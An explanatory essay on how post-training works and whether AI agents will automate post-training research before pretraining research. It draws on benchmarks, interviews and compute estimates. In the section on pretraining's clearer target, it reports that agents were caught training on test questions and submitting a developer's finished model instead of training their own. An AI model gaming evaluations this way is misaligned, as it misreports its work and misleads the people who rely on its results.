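# Cheap experiments and the automation of post-training research

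## What post-training research is and what an experiment in it involves

Post-training is the training a language model receives after pretraining. It turns a general predictor of text into an assistant, or into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Much post-training research consists of short, fairly cheap training runs that start from an existing model, and AI agents can now write the code for such a run, launch it and read the results. Agents may therefore speed up post-training research before they speed up other AI research, particularly research on pretraining. If so, the abilities that post-training strengthens, such as mathematics and programming, could advance faster than the pretrained models themselves, and developers who cannot afford to pretrain a large model could gain these abilities by post-training one that somebody else has released.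 It is less clear how much this would add to AI progress as a whole, because there may be a limit to how much post-training can improve a given starting model.

### From text prediction to reasoning

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. During pretraining, a program has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. The prediction loss measures how wrong the predictions are on average. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their pretraining text was about 5.9 trillion tokens long, with three quarters of it from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers and code. Pretraining produces what is called the base model.

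A base model continues text, so if it is given the question "Pencils cost 2 euros for three; what do twelve cost?" it may answer, or it may continue with another exercise, as a schoolbook would. This can severely lower its test scores. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), four small base models averaged 8.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which random guessing would score 25%. Over seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the same models averaged 7.5% in the normal set-up and 18.1% when the testers dropped the chat format and put a few worked examples before each question. So some of what post-training appears to teach is only how to put an answer into the expected form.

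Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For the pencil question, the answer might read: "Twelve pencils are four groups of three. Four groups at 2 euros each cost 8 euros." The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on text that shows how an assistant should respond. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented post-training effort, used about 939,000 prompts for this stage.

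Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. For the pencil question, one answer might form the four groups and get 8 euros, while another multiplies twelve by two and gets 24. A person or another model marks the better answer, and training makes it more probable relative to the worse one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict human judgements and then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DPO as solving the same problem "with fewer moving parts".

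Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no sample answer. The model writes its own answers to the pencil question, and a short program extracts the last number from each and compares it with 8. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a common version in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and the algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group. Lambert and colleagues, who named RLVR, set the reward at 10 instead of 1 and wrote similar checks for instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. Because the program checks only the final number, an answer that reaches 8 through faulty working still earns the full reward.

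Lambert and colleagues tested their model after each stage, so their results give an idea of what each stage contributes. The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter version, and each column builds on the one to its left.

| Test | After SFT | After preference optimization | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
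| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

RLVR seems to be only a small final step in this example, which dates from 2024 and involves a model that gave fairly short answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now describes RLVR, and reasoning training generally, as the main innovation in post-training. In the Olmo 3 family's reasoning models, SFT teaches the model to think at length by training it on sample answers that contain long written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues report that preference optimization then improved the model beyond what SFT alone could achieve, and that RLVR produced larger gains after preference optimization than directly after SFT. Their base model with 32 billion parameters scored 43.8 on MATH, and the strongest reasoning model they built on it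 scored 96.2. The two tests present the questions to the model differently, so the gap is only a rough measure of what post-training added.

The boundary between the stages has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, the second of their three stages of base-model training, specifically to prepare the model for post-training. A reasoning model's score is therefore partly due to work on the base model, which makes it harder to tell how much post-training can do by itself.

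### Two experiments compared

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "training recipe" to mean the data, the training objective, the method and its code, the hyperparameters, the order of the stages, and the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from which training starts. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which governs how strongly each example changes the model's parameters. Most post-training experiments change one part of the recipe and keep the rest fixed.

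An experiment by Lambert and colleagues on how to set up RLVR shows the usual steps. They started every run in the main series from the same checkpoint, which had already gone through SFT and preference optimization. The data were the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, each with a known numerical answer, and a few lines of code computed the reward by comparing the last number in the model's answer with the known one. They trained several copies of the checkpoint that differed only in the strength of a penalty that keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. They then tested the copies on GSM8K problems outside the training set and on the rest of their test suite, and compared the scores with one another and with the starting checkpoint's.

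RLVR raised the score on the skill it targeted. The average over all tests did not always rise with it, and runs that drifted further from the starting model usually had lower averages. Lambert and colleagues used each result to choose the next run. They tried a weaker starting checkpoint, which reached the same rewards in training but usually did worse on the test problems. They also tried adding a learned reward model's scores to the automatic check, found that this mostly added noise, and went back to the check alone.

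Pretraining researchers cannot work this way, since nobody can afford a full pretraining run for every idea. They rely on proxy experiments, which are small, cheap runs meant to predict what a change would do in a large one. Ettinger and colleagues needed to decide in what proportions to mix web pages on different topics, academic papers and code. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture. Each model had 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the largest model they planned. Models this small do no better than chance on many mathematics, programming and multiple-choice tests, so instead of counting correct answers, the team measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the correct answer, a quantity close to prediction loss. They fitted a statistical model to these measurements to predict the effect of any mixture. For the full run, they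 used the mixture with the best predicted result among those they had enough text to make.

The plainest difference from pretraining is that runs in a post-training series share a base model, so a difference in scores comes from the recipe, apart from noise. A pretraining experiment produces the base model, and researchers may vary its size, its architecture and all of its data. Because a post-training series starts from one base model, what a team learns may hold only for that model. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is less developed than that of pretraining, and that they had to search for good settings again for each base model.

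The time one loop takes also differs between pretraining and post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Within those nine days, the team compared four learning rates for SFT in parallel in 36 hours and spent another 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. A similar comparison for preference optimization took about 18 hours of computing, and the reinforcement learning runs took about five days. Pretraining researchers can get answers much sooner than 47 days from small proxy experiments, but it takes weeks to learn whether those answers were right for the large model. Post-training researchers also work at reduced size (the Olmo 3 team developed its post-training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer), but they can check the recipe at full size within days. Some post-training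 runs are long as well. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, and the model kept improving.

Results are easier to measure in pretraining than in post-training. Prediction loss is a single number that changes smoothly and that researchers can compare across runs. Zhou and colleagues point out that post-training has no common measure like this, because its stages minimize losses on different scales. To find out whether a recipe is better, researchers have to train a model with it and then test the model on benchmark questions, which takes a long time when a reasoning model writes pages of working for each one. The scores are noisy, and a recipe can raise them on one benchmark while lowering them on another, as the falling safety row in the table shows. However, task scores are closer than loss to what developers want from a model.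 Zhou and colleagues note that even in pretraining, models with similar losses can differ in what they can do.

### What a research agent takes over

A research agent is an AI system that writes code, launches experiments, reads the results and decides what to do next. Rank and colleagues describe its two parts, a language model that does the reasoning and a program around it, called the scaffold, that carries out the actions. The scaffold shows the model the current state of the work, runs the command that the model writes, adds the output to the record and repeats the process. This lets the model edit files, run programs, search the web and keep notes over a long session. Some agents cover more of the research process. The AI Scientist, one of the systems that *AutoTrainess* (2026) reviews, also proposes research ideas and drafts papers.

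Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of one agent at work. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. It had ten hours and a single graphics processor to train the base version of Google's Gemma-3-4B to score as high as possible on HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions. The agent first tested the base model on 20 problems, and it scored zero. The agent then searched the web for training data and wrote an SFT program, with a filter to remove examples that resembled the test problems. Its first run, on about 203,000 examples, was far too large to finish in time and stopped at 38% after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing. After the agent identified and downloaded the file, the model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left,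 the agent trained once more, on 30,000 examples, and the model reached 37.3%.

This agent carried out every step of the loop that Lambert and colleagues had gone through, except choosing the base model and the test. It used SFT throughout, even during the hours when its first plan was failing. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a broader role. The agents chose data and methods, modified training algorithms and read one another's results, while people set the goal and the measure of success and decided when the campaign would end.

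### Three things that "automated" can mean

Claims that agents have automated post-training research can refer to different achievements. The most modest is running a given recipe. A person decides what to train, on which data and with which method, and the agent writes and debugs the code, monitors the run and reports the scores. Post-training research involves a lot of engineering, so this saves labour, but people still choose every experiment.

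An agent that improves a recipe decides what to change in the next run and keeps the changes that raise the score. Agents differ in how much they are free to change. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) contrasts a search through a list of options that people drew up in advance with an open-ended search in which the agent designs the pipeline. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that matters more for judging agents, between executing a strategy and revising it. Execution covers fixing bugs, reformatting data and tuning hyperparameters, while revision means changing the training algorithm, the source of the data or the sequence of stages when the evidence calls for it. Trying ten learning rates and switching from SFT to reinforcement learning both count as improving a recipe, but only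 the switch requires the agent to conclude that its plan was wrong.

Inventing a method means producing a new training procedure, such as DPO or RLVR when each was introduced. The distinction between inventing a method and improving an existing one is not always clear. Lambert and colleagues presented RLVR as new and, in the same paper, as a simplified form of earlier techniques. A workable test is whether other researchers can use the procedure on their own models, outside the experiment that produced it.

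These meanings are easy to confuse. Zhou and colleagues report that four agents brought a small base model, on average, to the level of the assistant version its developer had released. This is strong evidence that agents can improve a recipe. But they also report that the agents did this by recombining known methods, with small changes of their own, so the result is only weak evidence about whether agents can invent new methods.

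The three kinds of automation would also speed up research by different amounts. Agents that only run recipes let researchers do more experiments per week, but the supply of good human ideas still limits progress. If agents can improve recipes without supervision, the limit shifts towards the quality of the tests and towards a compute bottleneck, in which progress depends on the computing power available for experiments rather than researchers' labour. A recipe tuned to one base model may lose much of its value when the next base model arrives, while a new method is more likely to carry over.

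## The argument that post-training research will be automated first

Research agents could add labour to any branch of AI research, but there is an argument that they will speed up post-training research before pretraining research, because post-training suits them better and they could do much more of it before computing power ran short. Few people have made this argument outright. Its strongest form combines five reasons that benchmark designers, AI researchers and forecasters have mostly given separately.

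1. Runs on a fixed base model are cheap, so a team can do many in parallel. Somebody has already paid for the pretraining, and agents can also start from one another's half-finished models. In the campaign that Zhou and colleagues organised, four agents ran 500 jobs in 104 hours, for about $11,800 in all, and took over a teammate's checkpoint 57 times. It is also easier to add agents than to hire researchers. Anthropic researchers, who set teams of agents to work on a problem in AI safety, write that scaling up such teams is "far easier and cheaper than scaling humans".

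2. Results come back in hours, so an agent can learn from them within one session. For Zhou and colleagues' agents, a typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes. One agent noticed that its model kept repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next token, as it had to on most of the test. Reinforcement learning had not cured this, because in training the model chose its tokens partly at random and then rarely got stuck. The agent switched a quarter of the training answers to the test's way of choosing tokens and rebuilt its set of training problems, and the next version scored 57.3 instead of 49.7.

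3. Automatic checks and standard benchmarks give agents a clear target. With automatic grading, an agent can find out by itself whether a change helped. There is also a human result to aim for, since many developers release an assistant version alongside the base model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, considers these versions a very demanding standard (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*). Clear targets may also make the agents themselves better at this work. As Wehner, in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, points out, research with easily verified results lends itself to reinforcement learning, so developers could train agents on it directly.

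4. Open base models and training libraries make the work accessible, and much of the know-how is public. Anyone can download a small base model, a training set and the code for supervised fine-tuning. Rank and colleagues expect agents to find simple fine-tuning easy because it is so common on the internet, and therefore in the text from which the agents' own models learned. Further documentation still seems to help. Lim and colleagues gave an agent several aids, including a collection of recipes and known pitfalls from widely used training libraries, and its average score fell from 48.6 to 43.6 when they took the collection away. However, Zhou and colleagues note that developers usually publish their final recipe and leave out most of the experiments that led to it.

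5. Gains from post-training are large relative to their cost. If cheap runs could produce only slight improvements, it would matter little how quickly agents could do them.

### Gains measured in computing power

A technique that adds ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with one that adds five on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

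Suppose a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique applied. If a model without the technique would need an estimated compute C′ to reach that score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, if fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model without this fine-tuning would need five times the training compute to score 55%, the gain is 5.

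Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running their own experiments, so they could often estimate only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain at more than 20. Their survey also included techniques that involve no training, such as asking a model to reason step by step. The table shows some that do count as post-training.

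| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: learning to use several tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about dates | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT: learning to answer questions with a web browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 on science and engineering tests, more than 67 on mathematics | About 10% |
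| Learning from a larger model's detailed explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
| InstructGPT: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The InstructGPT figure is probably so large because further pretraining does little to teach a model to follow instructions, so a model without the technique would need an enormous amount of it to catch up. A gain on one test should therefore not be read as a gain in general ability. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative together. They also left out development costs such as human labour. An agent that needs fifty attempts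 to find a good recipe uses compute on all fifty, so counting only the final run understates the resources that post-training requires.

These estimates are out of date because they cover techniques from 2023 or earlier and include no reasoning models. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, provides a newer estimate. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute would have matched a reasoning model's score. On a set of difficult science questions, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored as well as the curve predicts for a model with about nine times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Across several models and tests, the gains were equivalent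 to multiplying pretraining compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

Only part of this gain came from training. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, which makes each answer more expensive. By comparing versions of Anthropic's Claude with and without extended thinking, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to the longer thinking. The two parts multiply, so a tenfold gain would mean about threefold from each. The estimate depends on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model came from.

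Even an improvement by a factor of 3 would be a good result for 20% more compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies often find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and only occasionally 10. OpenAI also seems to have judged post-training a good use of compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training for a smaller model.

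### Why the cost of experiments matters most

Together, the five reasons imply that agents should be able to speed up post-training research, because they know what to do, can try many things, and soon find out what worked, and the potential gains are worthwhile. The reasons don't by themselves show that agents will speed up post-training research before pretraining research, which also has public code and a clear target in the prediction loss. Post-training would need an advantage that pretraining lacks, and cheaper experiments are the best candidate.

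A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Each month, a team can do only as many experiments as its researchers have time for and its computers can run. Suppose the computers can run either 400 post-training experiments or 20 pretraining experiments that are large enough to be informative, and the researchers have time for 20 of either kind. If agents multiply the available labour by ten, the team can do 200 post-training experiments instead of 20, but still only 20 pretraining experiments, because it has no computing power for more.

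Agents could still help pretraining research by choosing better experiments or making the code run faster. The difference would also disappear if much smaller pretraining experiments were just as informative, since the team could run 200 of those too. And using less computing power per experiment only raises the limit on how many experiments a team can run. Zhou and colleagues' agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish, while the graphics processors were busy almost throughout. Computing power was therefore already the limit in that campaign, even though each job was small.

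Wehner's forecast also depends mostly on compute. To predict the order in which AI would make ten areas of AI research ten times faster, Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings meaning easier to speed up. The ratings combine the judgements of three AI models with Wehner's own, which were based on skimming papers from each area. After weighting, post-training scored 6.21 and pretraining 5.37.

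Post-training and pretraining scored almost the same on quality of feedback, at 7.38 and 7.50, and pretraining also scored slightly higher on the amount of public material AI systems can learn from. The large difference was in how far progress depends on labour rather than compute, where post-training scored 4.38 and pretraining 2.12. With Wehner's weights, this factor accounts for 0.66 of post-training's 0.84-point lead. Shorter tasks contribute another 0.22 and a smaller need for original insight 0.11, while the remaining factors slightly favour pretraining. If the two areas had the same compute rating, post-training would lead by only 0.18 points, which is too little to support a forecast.

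If Wehner is right, agents can do post-training research because it has clear targets and public know-how, and it would speed up before pretraining research because its runs need less compute. But the ratings are rough. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast, asks readers to take it lightly, and warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. A rating of 4.38 out of 10 also means Wehner sees compute as a considerable obstacle in post-training, though a smaller one than in pretraining.

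### Who has made the argument

Wehner comes closest to concluding that post-training research will be automated first, but still ranks other areas of AI research above it. Work on agent scaffolds scored 7.35, and work on making training and everyday use of models more efficient scored 7.09. Post-training was level with the generation of training data, at 6.22. The forecast covers only the order in which the areas speed up and gives no dates.

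Clark makes a related prediction, based on the cost of models rather than the stage of training. In *Import AI 455*, from May 2026, he gives a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He thinks a model could first be shown training its successor from start to finish within a year or two. He expects that model to be well below the most advanced, because the most advanced models are "a lot more expensive" and take a great deal of human work. In his view, much AI research consists of variations on existing experiments, and many research tasks, such as cleaning data and launching runs, take a person only a few hours. This description fits post-training well, but Clark applies it to AI research in general.

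Two months earlier, in *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) was more specific about post-training. He observed that tests of AI systems as AI researchers had until then mostly covered training base models and the low-level programs that run on AI chips. He predicted that within two years, AI models would be able to take a goal and, on their own, find a suitable open model and improve it for that goal. He did not say whether pretraining research would take longer to automate.

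Researchers who build tests and tools for post-training agents give several of the same reasons, but to explain why they chose to study post-training. Rank and colleagues call it "central yet tractable", because standard tests measure improvements directly and because it has brought large gains in reasoning, tool use and safety. They compare their benchmark with one in which agents speed up the pretraining of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and note that post-training let them use larger models in a more realistic setting. Lim and colleagues describe post-training as a "concrete testbed" for AI systems that improve AI systems, and mention its mature infrastructure and standard benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the part of AI systems improving AI systems that is "open to study".

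Conditions that make automation easier to study are some evidence that it will be easier to achieve, since agents and the people who test them both need affordable runs and clear scores. But these conditions also affect which results become public. Researchers outside the largest companies can afford to test agents on post-training, but rarely on pretraining at a realistic size. Published successes would therefore appear in post-training first even if agents inside those companies were speeding up both kinds of research equally.

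## The arguments that it will not

There are two arguments against the idea that agents will speed up post-training research first. One is that agents will speed up pretraining research just as soon, or sooner, because pretraining researchers have a better way to measure progress. The other is that a shortage of computing power and good judgement holds back both kinds of research, so agents won't speed up either much. Most people who defend these arguments defend only parts of them, in discussions of AI research in general. Nathan Lambert, the first author of Tülu 3, defends parts of both in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects.

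### Pretraining offers a clearer target

Pretraining researchers have a lot of practice at learning from small proxy experiments. To test how far researchers can trust such runs, Ai2, the institute that built Olmo 3, ranked models with 150 million parameters and used the ranking to predict which would be best at 1 billion. The prediction was right about 80% of the time. An agent could run hundreds of experiments this small. However, the 1-billion-parameter models were only about seven times the size of the small ones, and the larger Olmo 3 model is 32 times the size of those.

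Researchers use scaling laws to look further ahead. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small runs, that predicts how the loss will fall as models, training data or compute grow. A simple version is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. A and α determine how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks. Suppose that runs costing 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. The loss falls by 0.20 and then by 0.16, which is four fifths as much. The formula therefore predicts a further fall of 0.128 at 1,000 units, to about 2.51. A researcher who does this for two designs can choose the one with the lower predicted loss at full size, even if the other is ahead in the small runs.

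Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, describe scaling laws as an efficient way to choose training data, model architectures and optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters). They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to results from 485 published models, because there had been little research on how best to fit such laws. Fitting scaling laws takes more work than simply ranking small models, but in Ai2's test it gave no better predictions.

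Loss is also a convenient measure for an agent to improve. It is averaged over many tokens, so small improvements are detectable, and a model can't lower it much just by learning the expected answer format. Agents could still cheat by training on the test text, but benchmark scores seem to allow more kinds of cheating. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on test questions and submitting a developer's finished assistant model instead of training their own.

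The ease of checking matters because agents are much better at work that a program can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, as of March 2026, publicly available models could complete software tasks of this kind about half the time even when the tasks would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. The estimated length is much shorter for tasks that models complete reliably. In his talk *the era of (auto) research* (2026), Elie Bakouch, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, recommends testing and training agents on pretraining speed contests, in which people and agents try to reach a set loss as quickly as possible, because the runs are short and the rules are clear. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that developers of large models have adopted at least one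 method from these contests.

Post-training scores are a less dependable guide. In Rank and colleagues' repeated runs, small models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on a test of calling outside programs correctly, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points. Those trained by GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. The agents made different choices in each run, so the variation isn't only measurement noise, but one successful run is still little evidence that an approach works.

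A score can also rise without the model getting better at what the developer wants. A-EVO Lab describes an automated post-training system that raised its internal score to record highs in one area while the score on the external target didn't change. A-EVO Lab says the system detected this and began looking for changes that lowered the internal score and raised the external one. It could do this because it had a second, better measure. Many of the things people want from an assistant may have no such measure. In an interview with Lambert, the AI researcher Ross Taylor described an "evals crisis", a shortage of good tests for the most advanced tasks, such as automating research.

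Testing may also get slower as models improve. A reader of Wehner's forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, points out that if a model can do tasks that take a week, the obvious way of testing it takes far too long to be useful. Researchers then have to find a faster test or a proxy that is quick to measure. Pretraining researchers already have such a proxy in loss, which they can measure just as quickly on a very capable model as on a weaker one.

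Modern post-training recipes make it even harder to tell whether a change has helped. Lambert lists the stages for GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, as SFT followed by three rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round is for reasoning, the second for tasks in which the model acts on its own, and the third for general use. A change to SFT may look good immediately but do harm two stages later, so the team has to run the later stages to find out. Lambert estimates in his essay that more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at other things. If so, an agent could make rapid progress on a benchmark and still leave most of the hard work to do.

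Lambert's essay also gives a good reason to doubt that pretraining will be automated first. Scaling laws predict only the loss, and a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful to people, whereas post-training researchers can often test a model on the tasks they train it on. Ben West, commenting on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, suggests that a large number of mediocre ideas for improving pretraining is probably not very useful. If pretraining needs a few excellent ideas, cheap labour from agents will help it less.

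Even with a clearer target, pretraining would catch up only if small runs were good enough to replace most of the large, expensive ones.

### Compute and judgement hold back both

The second argument is that small runs are probably not good enough in either field. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes AI companies as "constrained by computational power to run experiments, not by researchers". On this view, a company that adds thousands of agents would mostly end up with more experiments waiting for compute.

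Post-training runs are cheaper, but a method that works on a small model is valuable only if it also works on a large one, and some valuable methods don't work on small models at all. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), an AI researcher gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as a possible example, because it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. If so, a team of agents that tried it only on models that small would have dropped one of the most important methods in post-training. METR cites a similar finding about AI methods more generally, that the biggest efficiency gains have come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

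People who can tell which questions are worth pursuing are also scarce. Lambert expects agents to take over hyperparameters, configuration files and minor experiments, but he thinks the final limits will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Agents that share a model tend to come up with similar ideas, so each additional agent contributes less. Somebody also has to direct them. Lambert writes that a researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but that few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He also doubts that companies will let agents decide on their own how to use billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

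Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents make a share p of the work s times faster and leave the rest as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a researcher spends 80% of a project writing and running code and 20% deciding what to do. If agents write and run the code ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if they do it instantly, the project can't go more than five times faster. Anthropic reports a similar effect in its own work, where human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

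However, cheap runs can partly make up for a shortage of judgement. A researcher who can afford only one large run needs to choose it well, whereas one with cheap runs can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. The jobs in Zhou and colleagues' campaign cost about $24 each, so a bad guess cost little. This makes judgement less important in post-training than in pretraining, at least while a clear score shows which guesses were good. Cheap runs help less with the problem Lambert describes, where a model has to improve in many ways at once and no single score is enough.

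### What AI researchers said in interviews

In three interview studies, researchers described what they see as the main obstacles. The studies covered AI research as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about which part agents will speed up first.

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, and coding and debugging as equally important but much slower. All eight expected automating engineering to be the main source of faster AI research over the following five years, but they disagreed about how large the effect would be. Two predicted that agents would carry out experiments from a description in ordinary language, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only a modest effect, and one of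 the eight considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between.

Owen's participants also listed weaknesses that AI systems would have to overcome, including poor reliability, difficulty with open-ended planning and a lack of novelty. Reliability matters especially in research because when an agent reports that a method failed, the researcher has to work out whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake. One participant expected open-ended planning tasks to be harder to automate, such as telling an agent that a model scored 75% on a test and asking it to figure out how to raise the score to 80%. In 2026, Rank and colleagues gave agents almost exactly this task, and the better agents made some progress.

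For Forethought's study, Leibowich and colleagues asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original. The copies would do 900 times as much thinking, while the compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. The table shows their estimates of how much faster AI progress would be, and of how much time a project would save on its experiments by running them at a smaller scale wherever possible.

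| Researcher | Pace of AI progress in the scenario | Speed-up from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 years in 4 or 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 15–20% |

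Even in the most optimistic estimate, 900 times as much thinking produces only 20 times as much progress. The five researchers disagreed sharply about how much smaller experiments could help, and the two who expected the most from them were also among the most optimistic about the overall pace. With so few people this may be chance, but it fits the argument that the pace depends heavily on whether small runs can stand in for large ones.

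Some of their answers favour post-training, and count against the claim that the same limits hold back both fields equally. One researcher said that fine-tuning uses quite a small fraction of compute and is short of talent instead. Forethought also reports that reinforcement learning experiments tend to have more coding errors than other experiments, so they would benefit more if AI systems eliminated them.

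The group in Owen's study talked mainly about engineering, and the group in Forethought's talked mainly about compute. Both could be right, because the two studies asked different questions. Owen asked about work as it was, when people did most of the coding, while Forethought asked what would remain slow if thinking and coding were no longer scarce. Compute could become the main obstacle once agents have taken over the engineering.

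AI systems have improved considerably at research engineering since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that tests whether they can rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. This is evidence of progress in repeating experiments, but not in choosing which ones to run.

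*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the newest of the three studies, covers interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between thinking of research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected thinking of ideas to be harder for AI systems. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

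A professor in the same study saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. He described that work as a huge search through the decisions that affect a model in training, post-training or use, and expected the search to succeed with enough compute and effort. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw no obstacle either, whereas several academics expected major ones. Company researchers may know more about what their agents can do, but they may also have more reason to be optimistic. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and sought out some who had written about AI systems improving themselves, so the numbers don't represent AI researchers in general.

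### Where the three views disagree

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division at a workshop in July 2025, where some experts expected rapid progress towards highly automated AI research and others expected progress to level off much earlier. It warns that new data may not settle the matter, because each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works. A general figure for how much research has sped up would probably fit all three views about post-training. Five narrower questions are more useful because their answers would favour one view over another.

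1. Do small runs predict large ones? Researchers can rank several recipes on small models, train the same recipes at full size and see whether the order holds. If it holds for pretraining, agents can do most of that research cheaply too. If it fails in both fields, compute will hold back both.

2. Can agents already do the work? A team can compare a model that an agent has post-trained with the developer's own assistant version. The comparison should include abilities the agent wasn't trying to improve, since Lambert expects agents to do well on single scores and badly on many at once.

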